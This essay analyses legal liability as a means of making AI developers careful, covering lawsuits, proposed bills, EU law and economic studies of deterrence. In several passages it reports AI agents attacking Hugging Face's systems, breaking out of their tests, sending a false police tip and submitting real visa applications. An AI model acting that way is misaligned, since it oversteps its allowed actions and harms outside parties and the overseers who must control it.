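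LASST also had to explain why it could sue over an attack on Hugging Face. California's Unfair Competition Law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property, and LASST says it diverted work and resources to responding to the incident. It wants a court order against further unauthorised access. Private plaintiffs can't win damages under that law, so a victory might change how OpenAI tests its agents without compensating Hugging Face. OpenAI considers the suit meritless, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026).

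California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought his own suit on November 16. Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he accuses OpenAI of knowingly testing a dangerous product without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public, and that he calls the attack one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. That may be a good political argument, but its legal force is limited because courts in negligence cases treat industry practice as evidence of reasonable care and can still conclude that the whole industry has been careless.

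A California law signed in 2025 bars companies from avoiding liability by arguing that an AI system acted on its own. The law removes a defence but creates no new claim. A victim still has to prove carelessness, a defect or the intent that a hacking statute requires.

Some incidents may leave nobody with a useful claim. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing. A false tip wastes officers' time and could endanger the person it names, but if no one gets hurt, there may be no damages to award, even though the same failure could do serious harm another time. *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development* (Atkins, 2026) reports that a group of nonprofits has tried to act before harm occurs. On November 12, they asked a California court to freeze the development of advanced AI at five companies, including Google and Meta. Although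 they filed a lawsuit, a legislature or regulator would usually make the kind of order they want.

### The administration's preference for liability

The Trump administration has rejected new AI regulation and says liability can take its place. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate," according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). On October 9 the administration's new Super Intelligence Force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, but it didn't specify the penalty for failing to do so.

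That position assumes that existing law makes creators liable. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found legal experts much less sure. Few precedents establish how careful a developer has to be, or how to divide responsibility when a developer trained the model and a business gave it instructions. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told her it is unsettled whether companies have any duty to secure their models against contributing to harm. Weil, whom Stanciuc also quotes, warns that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that current law might hold nobody liable.

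Uncertainty about who would pay weakens deterrence even before any court has ruled. In the example from the first section, the developer takes high care only if it thinks the chance that it will have to pay for a disaster is above about 83%. A company may reasonably estimate a much lower chance if its lawyers say that nobody knows who would pay.

### Bills to fill the gaps

Several proposals would settle some of these questions. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act is the newest and one of the strictest for developers. The draft came out on October 7 (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

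Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy took a narrower approach in the AI Agent Accountability Act, which deals with hacking. Hawley had promoted the idea with the slogan "if you break it, you pay for it," and had written that companies should pay when they design agents recklessly, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. As MeriTalk summarizes the bill, a developer would be liable if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack and failed to add reasonable safeguards. That standard is close to ordinary negligence, which is easier to prove than recklessness. Unlike the slogan, though, it would exempt developers that had reasonable safeguards from paying for the damage their agents caused.

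The *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, from Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, would create a federal version of product liability for AI. It would apply to any case filed after enactment, even if the harm and the conduct behind it came earlier. It would therefore cover old releases, a possibility the previous section considered, and it includes the kind of explicit statement about past conduct that courts look for.

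The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, has drafted two model bills. The first, in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), would impose strict liability on frontier developers, but only above a high threshold of harm. The second, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, would end the argument in *Garcia* by declaring frontier models to be products and treating harmful outputs as part of the product.

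| Bill | Who is liable | Standard of fault | Harms covered | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLAIM Act (Trahan) | Developers | Strict: reasonable care is no defence | Harm to third parties, including harm by agents | Draft released October 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | Developers and operators of agents | Developers: no reasonable safeguards despite knowing, or having reason to know, that the agent could hack. Operators: knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage | Damage and loss from hacking, with criminal as well as civil liability | Announced October 2026 |
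| AI LEAD Act (Durbin and Hawley) | Developers, plus deployers who substantially modify or deliberately misuse a system | Defective design, failure to warn, broken warranty, or an unreasonably dangerous product | Harm to businesses and consumers | Introduced in the Senate, September 2025 |
| Catastrophic harm bill (Future of Life Institute) | Frontier developers only | Strict | At least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure | Model bill published July 2026 |
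| Frontier AI Product Liability Act (Future of Life Institute) | Frontier developers as manufacturers, plus distributors and deployers who helped cause the harm | A defect under state product law, judged with a list of added factors | Harm from a frontier model, with no minimum size | Model bill for state legislatures |

Another break-in like the one at Hugging Face would have very different consequences under each of these bills. The Hawley-Murphy bill seems to fit such a case closely, because a developer that knew its agents could hack and switched off their safeguards would have trouble arguing that its precautions were reasonable. Under the CLAIM Act, a victim might not need to discuss safeguards. The institute's catastrophic harm bill would probably not apply, since even the $100 million that Delangue demanded was a tenth of its threshold for property damage.

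Under the institute's product bill, a court would consider whether people could realistically have monitored and stopped the model, and how well the developer had tested it. The bill also addresses Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages companies from investigating dangers. Developers would have to keep records of their safety tests for at least six years, and a court could draw conclusions against a company that failed to produce them. A developer would gain little by skipping tests to avoid bad results, because inadequate testing would itself count as evidence of a defect.

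### The European Union

The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. EU governments must write the directive into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under rules from 1985. The directive makes manufacturers liable without proof of carelessness, but the victim still has to show that the product was defective, as in the United States. A court deciding whether a product was defective can consider its ability to keep learning after release.

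The directive also helps victims to prove their case. A person with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume a defect or causal link that the victim has shown to be likely, and the manufacturer then has to disprove it. This could matter a great deal for AI, because the victim of a model's failure usually has no access to the training data or test results. A manufacturer also can't reduce what it owes on the grounds that a third party, such as a hacker who exploited the defect, helped cause the harm.

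Two limits of the directive matter for AI safety. First, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of personal data files. A company in Hugging Face's position couldn't use the directive, and neither could a bank or a power company after a cyberattack. Second, manufacturers can usually escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available when they controlled the product. A developer might make that argument after an unprecedented failure, which could weaken the incentive that liability is supposed to give companies to look for undiscovered dangers. The argument would be less convincing if published research had already warned of the danger.

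In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, that would have filled part of the gap. It would have covered claims for carelessness, including those by companies, but would not have imposed strict liability. To make carelessness easier to prove, courts could have ordered developers and users of high-risk systems to disclose evidence. Once carelessness was proven, courts could have presumed that it caused what the system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so that October. Businesses that lose money because of someone else's AI system must therefore rely on the differing negligence and contract laws of 27 countries.

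### Strict liability or negligence

American judges could make developers strictly liable without waiting for Congress, by classifying frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity. That category covers uncommon activities that remain very risky even when people are careful. The institute thinks frontier AI qualifies. Critics can object that using AI is no longer uncommon, since businesses do it every day. Proponents can reply that only a handful of companies train frontier models, just as few people set off dynamite even though many live in buildings whose construction began with blasting. No one can be confident how a court would rule, which is a reason for legislatures to settle the question first.

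Anthropic took a position closer to negligence in its 2024 comments on SB 1047, a California safety bill. According to Weil, the company's letter proposed that developers pay if a catastrophe happened and their safety plans had fallen short of best practices in a way that contributed to it. Such a rule rewards companies for doing what the field already knows how to do, and protects a careful company from being ruined by liability for a stranger's crime. In reply, Weil points to the letter's own description of AI safety as a young field whose best practices are still being researched. If today's best practices can't make a powerful model safe, a company can follow all of them and still release a model it should have held back.

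The difficulty of proof is another argument for strict liability. Under negligence, victims have to reconstruct decisions that a developer made in private, possibly years earlier, which the institute considers an impossible burden. Strict liability removes that part of the case, but victims would still have to prove that the model caused the harm, which may be equally difficult after a cyberattack or an engineered disease. The European approach of shifting the burden of proof is a possible compromise, because it still requires a defect but makes the developer, who is better informed, do more of the explaining.

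A stronger argument for negligence is that strict liability can stop worthwhile projects when developers can't charge for all the benefits. The hypothetical project described earlier earns $200 million a year before safety costs and costs society $230 million. Strict liability leads the company to drop it, which is the right result if the project's earnings reflect its full value. But if the project also produces $60 million a year in benefits for people who never pay the company, such as patients who gain from published medical research, it is worth $260 million, more than it costs. A strictly liable company would still drop it, whereas under negligence the company would go ahead.

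Weil responds to the objection that strict liability hurts innovation by arguing that developers and customers should be willing to pay for the risks whenever the benefits are larger. This argument holds only for benefits that customers pay for. A supporter of strict liability could add that the government should subsidise the unpaid benefits directly, instead of letting companies impose unpaid risks. In principle this is the better solution, because the riskiest projects don't necessarily have the largest unpaid benefits. But legislatures may pass the liability law without ever passing the subsidy.

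Another concern is that deployers have less reason to supervise their systems if the developer always pays. The institute's catastrophic harm bill exempts deployers and users from its strict liability and cancels contracts that would make them reimburse the developer. But it leaves existing negligence claims in place, so a hospital that ignored obvious warnings about its AI system could still have to pay.

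### Legal protection in exchange for certification

Under Ball's proposal, developers could escape some of this liability by volunteering for private certification, which would protect them from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Several authorised bodies would compete to certify developers, each with its own technical standards and ways of checking compliance, and developers would have to meet a heightened standard of care.

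Ball's main argument is that the technology changes too quickly for a central regulator, and that rules based on a model's features become outdated. Thresholds written before "reasoning" models appeared, for example, failed to cover some of the most capable ones. He would therefore certify the whole company, including its research practices and internal processes. A private body could also pass safety information between developers who might break antitrust law by sharing it directly.

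Versions of this idea have reached legislatures. Connecticut enacted a pilot scheme in spring 2026 that lets the state approve up to five "independent verification organizations," whose certificates would help a company in court without shielding it completely (Weil, 2026, *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*). California's SB 813 was written to offer a full shield. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July, would instead require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers that report to federal overseers.

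Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks shopped around for credit-rating agencies that would approve their securities, and he expects developers to look for lenient verifiers too. Supporters answer that the government could revoke the licence of any verifier that was too lenient. Weil replies that the government would need experts who could check the verifiers' work, and the supposed shortage of such experts in government was the reason for using private bodies. Supporters also point to Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products at their manufacturers' expense and whose safety mark appears on billions of them. Weil thinks that system works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the people it might burn, so they demand honest testing, whereas the victims of a rogue AI agent may not be the developer's customers.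 He would rather have insurers do the checking, since they lose money if they get it wrong.

The earlier example shows why the standard a certificate requires matters. If it requires only standard care and gives complete protection, the developer spends $50 million, pays nothing for accidents, and has no reason to spend $150 million on high care. Even partial help in court, as in Connecticut, could have that effect. If a certificate for standard care cut the chance of having to pay from 100% to 70%, the total cost of standard care would fall to $190 million. High care would cost $230 million without the certificate and $206 million with it, so the developer would choose standard care.

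But if the certificate requires high care and gives complete protection, the developer can pay $150 million for it, or go without and face costs of at least $230 million. It will take the certificate, even if it slightly misjudges the risk. This is the best argument for Ball's side, because liability alone works poorly on a developer that underestimates the danger. The argument assumes that verifiers know what high care involves and will insist on it, even though a developer that dislikes their answer can hire a different verifier.

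Ball's protection would cover only misuse by customers, so a certified developer could still be sued if its own agents attacked someone during a test. The victim of an accident like the one at Hugging Face would have the same uncertain claims whether or not the developer was certified.

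## Does the threat of lawsuits make companies more careful?

In the simple model of care, a company that expects to pay for accidents spends money on preventing them. This is hard to check against real companies, because liability law tends to change at the same time as many other things and victims change their behaviour too. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) points out that a survey Shavell published in 2004 listed only four empirical studies of product liability since 1978. The best evidence comes from American laws that reduced liability in some states, or for some products, and left it unchanged elsewhere.

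### Doctors and hospitals

Currie and MacLeod's *First Do No Harm?* (2006) found that caesarean sections became more common after US states capped malpractice damages for pain and suffering. Many people would expect the opposite, because they assume that doctors who fear lawsuits perform too many caesareans, just to be safe. The study used records of millions of births from 1989 to 2001, when states changed their malpractice laws at different times. Complications of labour and delivery also rose after the caps, though only in some versions of the analysis, according to Healthcare Economist's *tort reform and birth outcomes* (2008).

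Another reform had the opposite effect. Under joint and several liability, a patient could collect the full award from a hospital even if the doctor was mostly to blame. When states limited each defendant to its own share, both caesareans and complications fell. Currie and MacLeod argue that doctors could no longer count on a richer defendant to pay for their mistakes. On that reading, both results are evidence of deterrence, because doctors performed fewer unnecessary operations when they faced more liability.

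The effects were weaker for high-risk births, where doctors have less choice about treatment, as one would expect if the law was changing their decisions. But states weren't assigned their laws at random, and a birth record can't show whether a particular caesarean was necessary. In *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Tort Reforms on Medical Malpractice*, Avraham (2007) analysed more than 100,000 settlement payments from 1991 to 1998 and found that limits on joint and several liability reduced the number of payments per year. If those limits exposed doctors to more liability, payments might have been expected to rise. Doctors may have become more careful, but suing may also have become less worthwhile.

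Later research on hospitals is mixed. Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, studied five states that capped damages between 2003 and 2005, and found that preventable injuries to hospital patients gradually became more common. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used a rule that barred active-duty soldiers, but not their families, from suing over treatment in military hospitals. Doctors spent about 5% less on inpatient care for patients who couldn't sue, and those patients did no worse on any outcome the researchers could measure. In that setting, the threat of lawsuits seems to have led doctors to provide more treatment without making patients safer.

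Reducing liability can even save lives. Carvell, Currie and MacLeod (2012), in *Accidental death and the rule of joint and several liability*, found fewer accidental deaths after states limited joint and several liability. They suggest that the limits gave rich defendants more reason to share the blame by bringing poorer ones into court, which made the poorer defendants more careful.

### Small aircraft

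The best-known evidence against the simple view that the threat of lawsuits reduces accidents comes from aviation. By the early 1990s, American makers of small planes could be sued over any aircraft they had ever built, including ones from the 1930s. In response, Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act in 1994, which ended most product liability claims against manufacturers over planes that had fewer than 20 seats and were at least 18 years old. About 70% of the fleet was already over that age. Helland and Tabarrok found that these planes had fewer accidents after the Act passed.

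Their explanation starts from the fact that both the manufacturer and the owner can prevent crashes. Let *q* be the manufacturer's spending on safety, *e* the owner's, *p(e, q)* the chance of a crash and *L* the loss. If the manufacturer has to pay a share *s* of the loss, it minimises

*q* + *p(e, q)* · *sL*,

while the owner minimises

*e* + *p(e, q)* · (1 − *s*)*L*.

Suppose a plane crash would cost $1 million, and a $2,000 inspection would cut the chance of one by half a percentage point, reducing the expected loss by $5,000. If the manufacturer pays 80% of the loss, the inspection saves the owner only $1,000, so the owner skips it. If the owner bears the whole loss, the inspection is worth buying, but the manufacturer has no financial reason to build a safer plane. However the two divide the loss, at least one of them has too little reason to be careful.

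Reducing the manufacturer's share therefore makes owners more careful and manufacturers less careful, so accidents could go up or down. The 1994 law made it possible to observe the owners' response separately, because a manufacturer can do little about the design of a plane it sold 18 years ago. *q* therefore stayed fixed while *s* fell.

Helland and Tabarrok followed a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003. Because accidents are rare, they drew half of the sample from planes that had been in accidents, then weighted the results to correct for the oversampling. After allowing for age, model and year, they estimated that losing liability coverage reduced a plane's chance of an accident by about 11%, from roughly 0.74% a year to 0.66%. They found almost the same reduction when they looked only at planes that turned 18 after the law passed. The published version of the paper put the figure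 at 13.6%, according to Tabarrok's Marginal Revolution blog post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013).

Reassuringly, the effect disappeared when they pretended that Congress had passed the law in 1987. But a direct comparison of 17-year-old and 19-year-old planes gave a reduction of about 15%, an estimate too imprecise to rule out chance.

Pilots also seem to have changed how they flew. Night flying, which is more dangerous, fell by about two thirds from an already low level, and owners retired more of their old planes. To avoid a sample of careless pilots, Helland and Tabarrok looked at accidents that investigators blamed entirely on the weather. In those accidents, pilots of exempt planes were more likely to have worn seat belts and filed flight plans. The data on flying hours are much weaker than the data on accidents, because they cover only two years after the law and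 don't record the age of individual planes.

Part of the effect may have come from liability. AVweb's *GARA* reports that the law shifted much of the liability to pilots, mechanics, owners and parts makers. If injured passengers began suing owners because they could no longer sue Cessna, owners may have become more careful for fear of lawsuits. Helland and Tabarrok doubt that victims recovered their losses from anyone else, because the law also protected distributors and other businesses. Their data can't show how many owners worried about being sued.

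The study also can't show whether liability makes manufacturers design safer planes, the question that matters most for AI developers. Its method works because the manufacturers had already made their decisions. A manufacturer designing a plane in 1995 knew it would escape most claims after 18 years, and may have spent less on durability as a result.

### Medical implants

Lawsuits can drive suppliers out of a market. In the 1980s, a small company called Vitek made jaw implants that used a DuPont material. The implants failed, Vitek went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont, whose material was worth only a few cents per implant. DuPont won most of the cases, but defending them was so expensive that it and other large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), Galasso and Luo found that patents on implants then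 fell by roughly a third compared with patents on other medical devices. Congress gave suppliers legal protection in 1998.

Patent counts measure invention, not safety, and some of the implants that were never developed might have hurt people. In an earlier study, the same researchers found that limiting doctors' liability led to fewer medical device patents, perhaps because doctors who feared lawsuits had been willing to pay for safer equipment. Liability can therefore encourage safety research when customers pay for it, and discourage it when a supplier earns a few cents but risks millions. A cloud company that rents computers to a small AI developer could be in DuPont's position, whereas a frontier developer selling its own model earns far more from the activity that creates the risk.

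### What chatbot companies did after families sued

No published study appears to have measured how liability affects AI developers' safety decisions. The closest evidence comes from the changes that Character.AI and OpenAI made after families sued them over harm to minors.

| Lawsuit | Safeguards that followed |
| --- | --- |
| October 22, 2024: Megan Garcia sues Character.AI | Same day: Character.AI announces pop-ups directing users to a suicide prevention line, reminders after an hour of use, and changes to its models for minors |
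| December 9, 2024: two Texas families sue Character.AI | December 12: it announces a separate, more restrictive model for teenagers. March 2025: it introduces activity reports for parents |
| August 26, 2025: Adam Raine's parents sue OpenAI | September 29: OpenAI launches parental controls. January 2026: it begins estimating users' ages so that it can restrict what minors see |
| September 2025: more families sue Character.AI | October 29: Character.AI announces that it will end open-ended chats for under-18s by November 25 |

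The order of events suggests that lawsuits had some effect, especially since the changes addressed the failures the families had described. But Character.AI must have started work on its first set of safeguards before Garcia sued. It may have expected the suit, or it may have been responding to her son's death eight months earlier.

By late 2025, the companies were also under pressure from the government. The Federal Trade Commission demanded information about chatbots and children from seven companies in September, and California passed a law on companion chatbots in October. Bad publicity could have produced the same changes even if nobody had sued for damages.

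Comparing these companies with one the families hadn't sued might help separate the causes, but Meta, which wasn't a defendant in the cases in the table, also moved to restrict teenagers' access to its AI characters. This could mean that publicity and regulators mattered more than lawsuits, or that Meta saw its competitors being sued and wanted to avoid the same, which is how deterrence is supposed to work.

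It is also unclear how much the new features improved safety. Parental controls don't help a teenager whose parents never switch them on. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, warn that companies may respond to liability with symbolic safeguards that help them in court but do little to prevent harm. Ending open-ended chats for minors was more than symbolic, because it removed the activity the families were suing over.

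### Hiding incidents

A company can reduce its expected payments by preventing accidents or by making sure that victims never find out about them. Schwarcz and Wolff describe how the second happens in cybersecurity. Insurers bring in lawyers soon after a breach, partly to protect the findings from disclosure in a later lawsuit. The lawyers sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards were in place, so even the insurer can't learn which ones work. Schwarcz and Wolff expect similar behaviour from AI companies, although their evidence comes from the cyber insurance market.

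*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) is more optimistic, arguing that thorough safety records protect responsible developers. It cites interviews in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that good documentation can greatly reduce a nuclear operator's liability. This answers part of Ramakrishnan's worry about companies that avoid investigating dangers. But the records help a company only if they show that it acted on what it found. A developer that discovers a serious danger and releases the model anyway would probably be better off in court without them.

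AI companies have often been slow to disclose incidents. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI and other developers revealed more cases of agents breaking out of their tests, often weeks or months late and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. The companies may have feared lawsuits, but they may also have needed time to investigate or failed to notice the incidents. Anthropic did disclose one of its incidents itself. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, writes that a model that was supposed to fill out a practice government form submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the real State Department website, and that Anthropic reported this to the government. None were processed, so Anthropic had little liability to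 fear.

A company might keep quiet about a serious incident because disclosing it would cost more. Suppose a developer discovers an incident for which it would owe $100 million if it told anyone. If it says nothing, there is a 25% chance that someone will find out and make it pay. The developer stays silent because silence costs it $25 million on average, compared with $100 million for disclosure.

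A government can change this by punishing concealment or rewarding disclosure. If a developer caught hiding the incident had to pay $500 million, silence would cost it $125 million on average, so it would report. If reporting instead reduced the bill to $20 million, the developer would also report, but the smaller bill would give it less reason to prevent the next incident. The loss of deterrence would be limited, because the developer had expected to pay only $25 million by staying silent. The worst policy is to reduce the bill to $20 million whether or not the developer reports, because it could then stay silent and expect to pay only $5 million.

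California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. A panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended in November 2026 that the deadline be shortened to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). But Schwarcz and Wolff note that the state's 2025 transparency law limits penalties to $1 million, even for incidents that kill more than 50 people. In the example, an extra $1 million penalty for concealment would add only $250,000 to the expected cost of staying silent.

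### The White House and legal relief

The Trump administration started with threats. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), the administration's Super Intelligence Force demanded immediate disclosure of incidents. Then, in October, the force's head, Jay Clayton, said it was considering mandatory reporting and told companies whose products hack websites that "you are responsible."

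On November 12 the task force turned to incentives, but reports disagree about who would benefit. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic account of a Bloomberg story that cited an unnamed official, says that officials urged agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, with a possible extension, so that AI companies would report serious ones. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* instead describes relief for companies whose defences are overwhelmed by AI, and quotes the task force's reference to organisations that "only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place." CNA, citing an administration statement, likewise reports a discussion about helping banks, energy companies and other critical infrastructure providers come forward without fear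 of legal consequences.

The second version seems more likely because it is based on the force's own words, and it would affect AI safety very differently. A hospital that reports an attack by an AI agent gives investigators evidence against the developer, so protecting the hospital could make the developer easier to hold liable. Protecting the developer would weaken its incentive to prevent attacks, unless the protection covered only incidents the developer reported promptly. In either case, agencies can decline to bring enforcement actions, but they can't stop private victims from suing.

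Aviation offers two models for narrower relief. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives fines and licence suspensions for pilots who report an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days, unless there was an accident or a crime. Under the 1994 aircraft law, a manufacturer can lose its immunity if it knowingly misled the agency or concealed information from it. A similar condition in an AI law would remove legal protection from a developer that hid an incident.

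### Contracts and withdrawn products

Developers can also use contracts to pass liability to their customers. OpenAI's 2024 terms of use, for example, capped the company's liability to a consumer at $100 or the amount the consumer had paid over the previous year, whichever was greater. Such a cap doesn't bind bystanders who never agreed to it, and courts often refuse to enforce one against someone who has been physically injured. A developer can also require business customers to reimburse it for damages it owes to victims.

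Shifting liability from the developer to the customer can improve safety if the customer is better able to prevent the harm. A bank decides which accounts an AI agent can access, so making the bank pay for unauthorised transfers gives it a reason to limit that access. But the bank can't retrain the model. In theory, it would demand a lower price for a riskier model, which would return the cost to the developer, but it may know too little about the model to judge the risk.

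A company can also avoid liability by withdrawing a product. Helland and Tabarrok report that Cessna and Beech left the small aircraft business over liability concerns and returned soon after the 1994 law. Typical manufacturers faced as many as 900 lawsuits a year in the early 1980s, compared with 80 in 2001. Withdrawing a product removes its benefits along with its dangers. Character.AI's restrictions on minors stopped harmless storytelling as well as dangerous conversations, and nobody has measured how much of each they stopped.

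### How far the evidence applies to AI

Small planes and childbirth regularly lead to accidents and claims. The fleet covered by the aircraft sample had 1,778 accidents in 1993, and an earlier study found that about a third of accidents led to litigation. Federal investigators look for the cause of each crash. Manufacturers and doctors therefore have a reasonable idea of how often things go wrong, who gets blamed and what it costs.

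Lawsuits over chatbots and self-harm are the closest AI equivalent. There are already dozens of them, the developer is known, and saved conversations show what the model wrote. AI companies can also respond faster than aircraft makers, since a developer can change a model on its own servers within days, whereas a plane may fly for decades with the same basic design. But a court may take years to rule on a model its developer has long since replaced, and the ruling may have little bearing on the newest one.

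The comparison is much weaker for cyberattacks by criminals, whose victims may never learn that AI was involved. Kierans and colleagues add that developers disclose so little about their testing that outsiders struggle to establish liability even when they know which model caused the harm. For a catastrophe without precedent, developers have no past claims to learn from.

The finding that pilots became more careful is also a poor argument for protecting AI developers from lawsuits by outside victims. Pilots can choose not to fly at night, but a patient can't make a hospital's software more secure. Congress recognised this difference in 1994, when it let people injured on the ground continue to sue the manufacturers of old planes.

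When a developer's own agents break into other companies' systems, the developer is known and its records can show what happened. Such incidents also happen often enough for developers to learn from them. But victims mostly do not claim damages, and even Hugging Face chose not to sue.

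## What if the harm is larger than the company can pay?

A company is judgment-proof if its assets and insurance wouldn't cover the damages it could owe. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) points out that someone with $30,000 treats an accident that does $100,000 of harm just like one that does $30,000, because either would take everything they have.

### How limited assets reduce care

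As in Shavell's 1983 model, the company counts only the smaller of the loss *L* and its assets, here called *w*. If victims always sue, then under strict liability it minimises

*x* + *p(x)* · min(*w*, *L*).

The table applies this to the AI developer in the first section, whose model could cause a $20 billion disaster. It gives the developer's expected yearly cost, including spending on care.

| Level of care | With $20 billion or more | With $10 billion | With $2 billion |
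| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $400 million | $200 million | $40 million |
| Standard | $250 million | $150 million | $70 million |
| High | $230 million | $190 million | $158 million |

The developer chooses standard care if it can pay only $10 billion, and no care if it can pay only $2 billion. High care is worthwhile only if it can pay at least about $16.7 billion, and standard care only if it can pay at least $5 billion.

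A company with few assets also takes on projects it should leave alone. The developer with $2 billion would go ahead with a project that earned more than $40 million a year, even though the project exposes other people to $400 million a year in expected harm. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage.

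Raising damages doesn't help here, because a developer with $10 billion loses the same $10 billion whether the court orders it to pay $20 billion or $40 billion. Higher damages can work when injurers often escape being sued.

Negligence works somewhat better than strict liability when the harm exceeds what the developer can pay, because a developer that takes reasonable care owes no damages. Under strict liability, care only makes a ruinous judgment less likely. Suppose the developer has $12 billion and courts require high care. Under negligence, standard care would cost it $170 million a year, including expected damages, and high care would cost $150 million, so it would choose high care. Under strict liability, expected damages would raise the cost of high care to $198 million, so it would choose standard care. With only $2 billion, it would take no care under either rule.

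Ramakrishnan uses this result to argue against strict liability for AI catastrophes. He imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could do $200 billion of damage. A basic safety programme costs $10 million and leaves a 1% risk, an advanced one costs $50 million and leaves 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and leaves 0.1%. He says negligence liability gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt either of the better programmes.

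On his figures, that incentive is large enough to make the developer adopt the advanced programme but not the comprehensive one. Under strict liability, the developer would choose the basic programme, at an expected cost of $60 million. If courts treated the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer would spend $50 million on it and owe nothing. If courts required the comprehensive programme, which is by far the best for society, the developer would have to spend $200 million to avoid an expected cost of $60 million. It would stay with the basic programme instead, so a demanding standard can produce less care than a modest one when a company has this little to lose.

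*On the Judgment Proof Problem* reverses Shavell's ranking of the two rules when care costs money. Shavell had assumed that care takes effort but doesn't use up assets. If care costs money, a company that the harm would bankrupt is partly spending what its victims would otherwise have received, so care effectively costs it less under strict liability. The discount is small for unlikely disasters. At a 1% risk, each dollar of care effectively costs 99 cents, so the comparisons above barely change.

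### Keeping assets out of reach

Companies can also choose how much of their assets they expose to lawsuits. Shareholders normally lose no more than they invested, and according to an article published by PRI, an investors' network, the same protection generally covers a parent company. A corporate group can therefore put its most dangerous work in a subsidiary that owns very little.

Small firms may also take over the dangerous work. Trout finds strong evidence of the judgment-proof problem in research on environmental liability, and cites a 1990 study of small firms entering hazardous industries, Ringleb and Wiggins's *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*. But small firms can enter an industry for many reasons, including lower costs, so a sudden change in the law offers a better test of liability's effect.

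Federal appeals courts had disagreed about when a parent company must pay to clean up its subsidiary's pollution under Superfund. In 1998, the Supreme Court's ruling in *United States v. Bestfoods* gave parents more protection than some of those courts had allowed. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) compared subsidiaries whose parents gained protection with other subsidiaries, before and after the ruling. Toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% where parents had gained protection. These subsidiaries spent less on controlling pollution, and the paper found no evidence that they produced more or that companies moved production between plants. The increase in emissions came mainly from the less solvent subsidiaries, as the model predicts.

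This is better evidence about manufacturers than the small-aircraft study, because the plants could still change what they did. It also suggests that the problem is limited, since most pollution control continued after the ruling, perhaps because regulators still inspected the plants. Routine emissions happen every day, so a company can learn what they cost it, but nobody has observed how companies respond when the danger is a single disaster that may never happen.

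A larger figure comes from a study of chemical companies described in the Strategic Management Society's *New Study Suggests Major Chemical Corporations Hide Most Polluting Activities in Subsidiaries*. Each additional layer in the corporate hierarchy was associated with 39% more toxic emissions. But companies may have moved already dirty plants into distant subsidiaries, in which case the extra layer hid the pollution without causing it.

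A large AI company could use the same structure by having a subsidiary with few assets test its riskiest agents. If the parent's engineers made the careless decisions, victims could still try to sue the parent for its own negligence, but they would have to find out who decided what.

### Could an AI company pay $20 billion?

Trout asks whether frontier developers could pay a judgment of about $20 billion, which he takes to be the most commercial insurers could cover for one company. His December 2025 article relies largely on figures from earlier that year.

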